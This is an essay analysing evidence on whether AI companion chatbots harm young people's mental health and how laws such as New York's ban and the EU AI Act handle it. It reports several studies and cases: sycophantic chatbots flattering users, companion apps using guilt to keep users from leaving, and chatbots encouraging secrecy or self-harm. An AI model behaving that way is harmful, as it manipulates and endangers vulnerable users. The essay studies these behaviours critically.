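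People are also bad at estimating how long they spend on a screen. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) found a correlation of only 0.38 between people's own estimates and records from their devices. Suppose that reports of chatbot use are equally rough and that the errors are unrelated to mood. A true correlation of 0.20 between use and depression would then appear in a survey as 0.20 × 0.38, or about 0.08. Because the number of people needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, the survey would need about seven times as many people as one that measured use accurately.

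Asking parents or doctors instead would probably be worse. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier, and 63 percent of those had told nobody. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares Reddit forums for parents and teenagers, finds that the two groups describe companion use differently.

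The outcome is harder still to measure, because nobody can observe loneliness directly. Researchers ask questions and turn the answers into a score, and the choice of questions can decide the result. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection for the same participants, that effect disappeared, and the only one left was that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

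A product can also help on one scale and hurt on another. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a three-wave study in which students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely at the next survey. They were also more anxious about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Few scales yet exist for the harms specific to chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, August 2026) presents a first evaluation of a Spanish-language scale for chatbot dependence. Until researchers settle on a few such scales, they will struggle to combine their results.

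### Comparison, time and access

The easiest comparison is between people who use chatbots and people who don't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. But depression may have led people to use chatbots, or losing a job may have led to both. A study of young people in *JAMA Pediatrics* also linked emotional use of AI to distress but could not establish which came first, according to uOttawa, the University of Ottawa's news service.

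Following the same people over time helps show whether distress or dependence on AI came first. Nagata and colleagues describe one such study of adolescents in China, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots cause the distress, but it is a single study, and Nagata and colleagues think distress and dependence may each contribute to the other.

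*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, links sustained heavy social use to less time with other people in person and lower well-being, but the evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured all three things in the same second survey, so the order among them is unknown, and use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The indirect associations were tiny, 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nearly two thirds of the original group also dropped out. The results could look too good if the users who did worst were the most likely to stop answering, or too bad if contented users were. The researchers adjusted for who dropped out, but nobody can check the adjustment against the missing answers.

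Random assignment removes the worry about who chooses to use chatbots, but researchers must still decide what the other group does. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured people before and after each chat over a week and found that their loneliness fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6, with the drop shrinking as the days passed. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with stronger comparisons. For two weeks, 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. For the girl who talks to a chatbot in bed, the relevant comparison is whatever she would otherwise have done with that hour, which might be sleeping, messaging a friend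 or watching videos.

A month-long trial can find only harms that appear within a month. To test attachment, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, which took extra time. People who had used it for four weeks were twice as likely to do so as people who had used it once. The chatbot's warmth made a difference only in the four-week group. A study with only a single session would have missed the effect, and nobody knows what more a three-year trial would find.

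No ethics board is likely to let researchers assign twelve-year-olds to use a companion chatbot every night for three years, so most trials use adults. Experiments with adolescents tend to be brief. *I am here for you* (2025) had adolescents judge two styles of chatbot, one that spoke like a friend and one that was plain about being a machine. They felt closer to the friendly one, with average ratings of 3.62 against 2.83, and trusted it a little more, but did not find it significantly more helpful. The friendly style appeals to teenagers, at least at first, but these ratings don't measure whether it harms them.

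Companies hold many of the missing facts. A chatbot's operator knows when each account was active and can often read every word, but it usually doesn't know whether the user later failed a grade or saw a psychiatrist. Schools and clinics have those records, and hardly anyone outside can link them to the chatbot data. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes a bill on children and companion chatbots as it stood that June. The bill provided for yearly independent audits and a process for researchers to use audit data, but only in anonymized and aggregated form, so they could not connect one child's use with that child's later diagnosis. It also required a default setting that deletes a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. That is good for privacy, but it would destroy the best record of what the chatbot had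 told the child.

### The arithmetic of small effects

Even a perfectly designed trial needs enough people to detect an effect. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as a standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

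With *n* people in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of √(2/*n*), in units of standard deviations. Studies are usually designed to have a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Meeting both conditions requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second). To detect a true gap of *d* standard deviations, each group therefore needs 2 × 2.8² / *d*², or about 16/*d*², people.

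Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400. If only 37 percent of participants answered the final survey, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, researchers would need to start with about 17,000 per group to finish with 6,400. They can reduce the number needed by asking everyone the same questions at the start and adjusting for the answers. If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.8, this cuts the number by nearly two thirds.

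Rare events require much larger studies. If 1 person in 10,000 develops an illness each year and a product doubles that risk, a one-year trial needs about 240,000 people per group to detect the increase. Researchers would expect 24 cases without the product and 48 with it. One solution is to study people for whom the event is common. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents who already have suicidal thoughts, such as patients from an inpatient unit, and frequently recording their chatbot use, symptoms and treatment. If 10 percent have an event each year, about 200 people per group are enough to detect a doubling. But a result from hospital patients may not hold for other children.

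An effect too small to detect often still matters across a whole population. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, 2.28 percent of people score more than two standard deviations above the average, a cutoff that can stand in for the point where a doctor would diagnose illness. If a product raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the cutoff is 1.95 standard deviations above the new average, and 2.56 percent of people score beyond it. In a population of 20 million, roughly the number of Americans aged 13 to 17, that is about 57,000 more ill people. This is an increase of one eighth, far short of the doubling that would let any one of these people prove causation from statistics alone.

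The real effect is probably less even, which can make more people ill. If the product does nothing to 95 percent of its users and raises the scores of the other 5 percent by a full standard deviation, the average shift is again 0.05. A trial that compares averages would get the same result, but the number of additional ill people rises to about 136,000. Trials also often exclude vulnerable volunteers for their own safety, so they might miss the harmed group altogether.

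### What the trials have found

The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It assigned 981 adults for four weeks to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned combinations made no significant difference to any of these, although people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse.

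Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have been worse off to begin with. The trial may also have missed differences between its nine groups. With about 109 people in each, it could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups, or about 0.2 when the groups were pooled by mode. More important, participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, and Fang and colleagues had no group that went without one, so their trial could compare kinds of chatbot use but could not show whether chatbots do harm.

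*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 participants to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health, but by the formula above, a trial of that size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

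Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial so far. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another 1,506 talked to one just once. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew instead. People with warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI company in the future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

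Yet the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out a large average effect over a month, but not the shift that produced 57,000 additional cases in the example above.

Other experiments look at sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In one of their two experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a more balanced chatbot, over eight exchanges. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point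 scale and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. This is solid evidence of an immediate effect on what people say they will do, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether the participants reconciled.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with a flattering, a neutral or an argumentative chatbot, and the rest used none. By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20), though they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing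 their friends with the flattering chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood. In a separate test, 54.6 percent of 500 people preferred the flattering chatbot to the alternatives, so a company that gives its users what they choose will tend to supply the version that left people less satisfied.

Some research finds benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several institutions, Flourish, an app built on psychological research to support students, improved their well-being. Flourish is very different from a companion app designed to keep people talking, so the trial provides little evidence about companion apps. Among 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have recovered anyway. Most reports of harm have the same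 weakness, so a regulator who counts one kind of testimony should count the other. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, which reviews evidence of both benefit and harm, treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented for some groups of users, but with no estimate yet of their causal effect on the population.

### The argument over social media

Researchers have already faced this problem with social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that the move to a childhood spent on smartphones and social media, between about 2010 and 2015, caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, wrote that the evidence did not support this claim. She said hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found none, or small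 and mixed ones. Where studies did find links over time, they suggested that troubled young people used the platforms more, not that the platforms had caused their troubles.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed survey data on more than 350,000 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways, varying which questions counted as well-being and which other factors they controlled for. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, an association only slightly stronger than that of eating potatoes.

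Haidt, Jean Twenge and two colleagues responded in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that averaging over both sexes and all kinds of screens had hidden a stronger link between social media and depression in girls. They also disputed whether 0.4 percent is small. Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation means a correlation of about 0.06, so people whose use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower, on average. If that association were causal, the effect would be slightly larger than the shift in the earlier example of 57,000 cases. Both sides can therefore accept the 0.4 percent figure and still disagree about whether it is small, because it predicts almost nothing about a given child but applies to so many children.

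Experiments have not settled whether social media harms mental health. Christopher Ferguson pooled them in a 2024 review and found an average effect of 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed brief trials, in which people may suffer a kind of withdrawal, with trials of several weeks, in which giving up social media seemed to help. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a much larger experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid more than 35,000 adults to leave one of the two platforms before the 2020 US election, the comparison group for one week and the treatment group for six. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, effects so small that it took tens of thousands of people to detect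 them.

The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use on adolescent mental health* (2025), Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims. Nearly all agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy smartphone and social media use was associated with problems such as lost sleep, but they considered the evidence of causation limited. In *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (2026), Remondi, La Tona and colleagues used a method that separates lasting differences between adolescents from changes within each one, and found links in both directions between problematic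 use and emotional symptoms.

This history supports neither side of the debate about bans as clearly as each tends to claim. People who wanted to act early can point out that the girls of 2012 grew up while researchers argued, and those who urged caution can answer that the effects, once measured well, were much smaller than the alarm had implied. But Allcott's participants were adults, so the best measurement still doesn't cover children.

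### Models change faster than studies finish

*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, February 2026) draws on SCAMP, a study that recruited London schoolchildren in the mid-2010s, before TikTok existed. Such delays are normal in research on development. If it takes a year to recruit twelve-year-olds, three years to follow them to age fifteen, and another year to analyze and publish the results, the whole study takes five years.

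Chatbots change during the time it takes to study slow harm. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026, but in November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. The models behind such services change too. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior on a ten-point scale and found that scores rose by almost a point a year. A user who kept the same habits for two years would have been exposed to steadily more of this behavior.

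Widespread chatbot use also makes it hard to keep a comparison group that doesn't use them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* quotes a 2025 Pew finding that 64 percent of American teenagers had used a chatbot and 28 percent used one daily. If researchers assign half their volunteers to use a chatbot and ask the other half not to, but 64 percent of the second group use one as much as the first group does, the measured difference shrinks to 36 percent of the true effect. The trial then needs nearly eight times as many people. To detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 3,100 people per group instead of 400.

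One remedy is to study a trait instead of a product. Because Kirk and colleagues varied warmth on a continuous scale, they could place later models on it. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, on a scale where 1.0 was the warmest version, and the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28. A regulator could place next year's model on the same curve without a new trial. This works only to the extent that warmth causes the harm. The curve won't help if the harm comes from a trait that nobody varied, such as remembering a user's secrets for years.

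### What weaker evidence can establish

Regulators usually have some evidence of harm even when they lack proof. A case report, a doctor's or journalist's account of one person, can show that a harm is possible and how it might happen, especially when there is a transcript. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* draws on a review of 36 cases from the press, which included psychosis, self-harm and suicide. The severe outcomes were concentrated among adolescents. The review cannot show how often such harms occur, partly because the press is more likely to report a child's death than an adult's breakdown.

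Chatbot use and suicide attempts also coincide by chance more often than it might seem. A federal survey in 2023 found that 9.5 percent of US high school students reported a suicide attempt. If 28 percent of teenagers use chatbots daily and the two are unrelated, about 2.7 percent of teenagers will still have done both. Case reports are therefore strongest where the transcript shows the chatbot supplying something the child did not already have, such as a method or encouragement.

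Safety tests can quickly establish what a product does before it is released. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluates chatbots across adolescent mental health conversations, and *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) simulates extended use, which avoids both the wait and the ethical problem of exposing real children. However, a simulated child can only react in ways that its designers or the model behind it would predict. Tests of the product's own conduct are more reliable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics when a user tried to say goodbye, including guilt and hints that the user was missing out. The tactics also kept people in the app longer. Establishing this doesn't require a twelve-month study, but it doesn't show whether those people were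 harmed.

Company data can show how common something is. OpenAI reported in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week. The figure shows how many distressed people depend on what the system tells them, but not whether the system caused their distress. Companies could investigate that, because they routinely test changes by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and could easily put 240,000 in each group. The same tests could track signs of distress along with time spent.

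When there is no randomized experiment, researchers can sometimes use a staggered rollout instead. Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004 and then to other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, matched those dates with a national survey of students' health. It compared changes at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting, which canceled out lasting differences between colleges and nationwide trends. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This estimate would overstate the harm if Facebook had tended to open first at colleges whose students were about to do worse anyway. It was also published 18 years after the rollout began, and it covers an early version of Facebook with no phone app or news feed.

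Chatbots offer fewer chances of this kind because companies tend to release them to whole countries at once. Laws that take effect on different dates in different places, such as Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, create some of these chances. A regulator could create more by requiring a company to give a new feature, such as long-term memory, to randomly chosen accounts some months before the rest, and to report what happened in both groups. Parents may well object to an experiment on their children, but companies usually give a new feature to all children on the same day, which exposes them without a comparison group.

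## How a category ban decides a case

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill, effective January 1, 2027, listing twelve features that a company may not include when its chatbot talks with someone under eighteen. One is carrying personal confidences over from one session to the next. Researchers may need years to find out whether this feature harms children, but a judge applying the law will not have to decide that, because the ban applies whether or not it does.

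### The parts of a ban

A category ban usually has five parts: a covered class, a forbidden act, a rule about what the defendant must know, a set of exemptions and a remedy. American bans on selling alcohol to people under twenty-one are an example. The class is drinks above a set strength, and the act is selling one to a person below the age limit. The knowledge rule varies by state. In some, a shopkeeper is liable even if the buyer looked thirty, while in others a convincing identity card is a defense. Exemptions cover uses such as communion wine, and the remedy is a fine or the loss of a license. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the buyer got drunk, and it is not a defense that the buyer poured the bottle away.

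Harm is still a reason for passing a ban. Gioino (2026), in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*, quotes Hochul as saying "there've been too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a federal bill on the same subject, opens with findings that AI companions expose children to grooming, addiction and self-harm. Legislators make such judgments once, for the whole class, so a company sued under the ban can't contest them by bringing experts to testify that its own product is harmless.

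### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Hochul signed, covers far more than companion apps. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface, written or spoken, that gives ongoing, adaptive responses to its users. The definition does not mention friendship, emotion or personality. An earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, covers only AI companions designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. The new act covers those systems and others, so it applies to ChatGPT and many homework helpers as well as Character.AI. This breadth fits how people use these products, since most of those who turn to AI for company use a general assistant.

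Since almost every chatbot belongs to the class, most cases will depend on whether the defendant provided "unsafe AI companion features", which the act forbids. The act lists twelve of these features without grouping them. Four seem to be there because the output is dangerous in itself, and the other eight mainly because legislators feared that children would become attached to a machine or be misled about what it is.

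| Feature banned in conversations with minors | Main reason | Likely proof |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Danger | A transcript |
| Encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults | Danger | A transcript |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Danger | A transcript |
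| Output that pursues engagement at the expense of the safety guardrails | Danger | Transcripts and design records |
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Attachment and deception | A transcript |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Attachment and deception | A transcript or the app's own screens |
| Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Attachment | A transcript |
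| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Attachment | A transcript |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Attachment | Transcripts and an agreed meaning of the word |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Attachment | A transcript |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before | Attachment | Transcripts or memory logs |
| Any other feature the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Attachment and deception | Depends on the regulation |

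Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that urges a child to hide her self-harm, so a legislature needs little research before banning it. The case against the attachment features is harder to make, because most of them are things a good friend does, such as remembering what you said last week, asking how you feel and having her own opinions. The objection is that a company has built a machine to do these things, perhaps to keep a child talking.

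The evidence for that objection is strongest for flattery, which had measurable bad effects in controlled experiments. It is weaker for warmth, which increased attachment but not distress, and there is hardly any evidence either way on long-term memory. The two entries on posing as human or sentient need less of this kind of evidence, because a company that tells a child its software is alive has lied to her whether or not she becomes lonelier. A few entries could go in either group. For example, a chatbot that presents itself as a child's therapist encourages attachment, but it may also keep her from seeing a real therapist.

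The fourteen-year-old's chatbot would break several of these rules in an ordinary week. If it asks on Tuesday whether she has made up with the friend she mentioned on Monday, it has used personal information from an earlier session. If it adds that she must feel hurt, it has also made an unsolicited remark about her emotions. The attorney general would need the transcripts and the company's records of how it checked her age. Meta's main defense against K.G.M., that her troubles had other causes, would be irrelevant.

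### What the company must know about age

The act defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under eighteen. Operators can't avoid the ban by not asking users' ages, however, because they may provide the listed features to a user in New York only if they have also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Read literally, the act prohibits an operator that never checks ages from flattering any user in New York, including adults.

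The same wording protects an operator that checks a user's age properly but gets the wrong answer. If a fourteen-year-old passes an approved check as an adult, the operator doesn't know her age and may keep supplying the features, so the act's protection depends on how well the check works.

The attorney general can issue regulations on which age-check methods are acceptable. Until those exist, an operator must use a method that reasonably guards against circumvention. It may take users at their word only when they say they are minors, so a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires keeping it. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety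 bill* that companies have little time to prepare, with 65 days between the signing and the date the law takes effect.

A company can avoid age checks by removing the listed features for everyone in the state, because the act allows a service without those features to talk to users whose age hasn't been checked. The developer of a plain research assistant might well prefer this to collecting proof of age from millions of adults. A companion service could not do the same, because its adult customers pay for warmth and memory.

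### Exemptions and remedies

Three exemptions remove some chatbots from the rule, and each applies only if the operator provides the chatbot solely for the exempt purpose. The first covers customer service, such as a bank's assistant that answers questions about accounts. The second covers efficiency improvements and research or technical assistance. For these two, the chatbot must also be unable to respond on other topics, so a general assistant that helps with research but will also discuss a breakup does not qualify. The third covers systems that a business uses internally or to make its employees more productive.

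The exemptions don't depend on whether a chatbot benefits a child. A counseling app that succeeded in a trial gets no special treatment, and neither does a parent who thinks a companion chatbot would help a shy son. A company can't use its terms of service to get around the ban, because the act voids any contract that waives or shifts liability for a violation.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and may do so against anyone who has broken it or "is about to". A court can order the company to stop, to return money and profits, and to destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. It can also award damages caused by the violation, the only remedy that requires proof of harm. If related companies arranged their corporate structure to escape liability, the court must hold them jointly liable. This makes it harder for a company to avoid liability by putting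 a risky chatbot in a subsidiary with no money, though it would not have helped Character.AI's creditors in an ordinary bankruptcy.

Civil penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the act does not define how to count violations. If each child is one violation, a company that supplied the features to 10,000 children without checking their ages could owe up to $250 million. If each forbidden sentence is one, the maximum penalty for 240 sentences to a single child would equal the $6 million award in K.G.M.'s case. A judge could consider actual effects in choosing a lower figure, so evidence that the girl was happier might reduce the penalty.

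The act gives families no right to sue, but it may help them in suits like K.G.M.'s. New York courts generally treat the breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. A family could therefore use the ban to establish that the company owed their child a duty and breached it. They would still have to prove that the banned feature injured the child.

### Barring children from the product

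The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and leave adults free to use them. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and does at least one of the following: (1) shows lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or (2) keeps up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity". On the day the act took effect, 180 days after becoming law, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account and restore it only after verifying that its owner was an adult. Like New York's law, the bill has no exemption for parental consent, so a user whom the check identified as a minor could not use the companion at all.

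A company could comply in New York by giving children a plainer chatbot. Under the GUARD Act, that would work only if the plainer chatbot fell outside the bill's definition, and the bill leaves some doubt about what the definition covers. For example, a teenager might tell a general assistant that her parents are divorcing, and it might answer kindly for an hour. The assistant would have engaged with an emotional disclosure, but the company could argue that one conversation is not a simulated relationship. If a court disagreed, the company might have to keep minors away from the whole assistant or build a version that changes the subject when a child is upset. The digital-rights group EFF considers the revised definition narrower than the earlier one but "unclear at the margins". It also warns that many Americans lack the identity documents, bank accounts or digital accounts on which the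 proposed age checks would rely.

The committee's changes show how much a definition affects what a prosecutor must prove. The bill senators introduced in October 2025 covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or therapeutic conversation, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what the designers intended. The revised definition depends mainly on how the chatbot behaves, which transcripts can show. The committee also narrowed the age-check requirement from every chatbot account to companion chatbots only.

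The bill also creates two crimes, each with a knowledge requirement and a fine of up to $250,000 per offense. A company commits the first by offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or supplies them with certain sexual material. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The sexual offense originally applied when a chatbot posed a *risk* of soliciting such conduct, but the committee narrowed it to what the chatbot does. A company could still be guilty if its chatbot solicited self-harm and no child followed the suggestion. The ban on minors itself carries civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

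The committee approved the GUARD Act 22-0 on April 30, 2026, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, reports that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, so the full Senate can vote on it, but the unanimous committee vote does not guarantee that it will. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that in October the two chambers were still divided over broader bills on children's online safety. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, tried to pass one of those bills by unanimous consent, Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked it.

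States have moved faster. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in a single year. California's new law takes a different approach from New York's, requiring companies to assess risks to children and undergo audits.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft for comment that combined several kinds of rule for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required a guardian's explicit consent before a company offered emotional companionship to a minor, so a parent could lift the restriction. Companies also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft also forbade companies to design services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. To enforce that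 last rule, a regulator would need evidence of what the company intended, which might be easy to find if an internal memo as blunt as Meta's about "tweens" existed and very difficult if nobody had written one.

### Both kinds of rule in one article

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, contains both category bans and rules that require proof of harm. Points (a) and (b) forbid manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, but only when the "significant harm" condition is met. The European Commission published guidelines on the article in February 2025. They don't bind courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

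According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a regulator applying point (a) has to show that someone put an AI system on the market or used it, and that the system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The regulator also has to show that these techniques materially distorted a person's behavior, or were meant to, and that the distorted behavior caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The guidelines add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm. Point (b) has the same requirements, except that the system must exploit a vulnerability instead of using those techniques. Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

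The guidelines recognize mental harm more broadly than American law usually does. They define psychological harm to include adverse effects on mental health and emotional well-being, which seems to cover distress without a diagnosis. Whether the harm is significant depends on how severe, intense, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, how vulnerable the affected people are, and its context and cumulative effects. Because cumulative effects count, a regulator can consider months of late nights with a chatbot together, even if one night would be trivial. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior, with suicide among the possible results. The guidelines also treat some risks that would be acceptable for adults as unacceptable for children.

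They help less when the harm to each person is small. However many people a practice affects, the effect on an individual still has to be material and significant, so a regulator cannot add up small injuries as the American FTC can. A chatbot that raised every teenager's depression score by 0.05 standard deviations would probably fall outside Article 5 if a regulator relied on that average. The regulator would have to point to the minority who became ill as a result and show that their illness was reasonably likely.

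The phrase "reasonably likely" and the requirement of only a plausible causal link both allow an authority to act before anyone is hurt. The plausible-link standard also sounds easier to satisfy than the American "more likely than not". A company can be in breach without intending any manipulation, but the guidelines excuse an incidental result if the company took suitable measures to prevent it. A companion service that clearly identifies itself as AI, gives users control and follows industry standards would have a respectable defense even if some children became dependent on it.

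Point (f) of Article 5 bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Like New York's list, it has no harm condition. A call center that uses cameras to score its agents' moods breaks the rule even if the agents like the scores and use them to get more breaks. The authority needs to show what the system does and where the company uses it. The legislators had already weighed the harm. In the act's preamble, they question whether such systems work at all, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils.

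The exceptions and definitions of point (f) still leave room for dispute. Under the guidelines, it applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pattern of keystrokes, so it does not cover software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails. An employer cannot use the medical exception for general monitoring of stress at work. A system that detects a pilot's fatigue is outside the ban because the act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The girl's chatbot is also outside the ban, even if it can detect sadness in her voice, because she is at home and the rule covers only workplaces and education.

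Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 5. But the best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot came under data protection law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had no proper way of checking users' ages. The authority did not have to show that Replika had distorted anyone's behavior or caused significant harm. Regulators have good reason to use a rule that doesn't require proof of injury when one is available.

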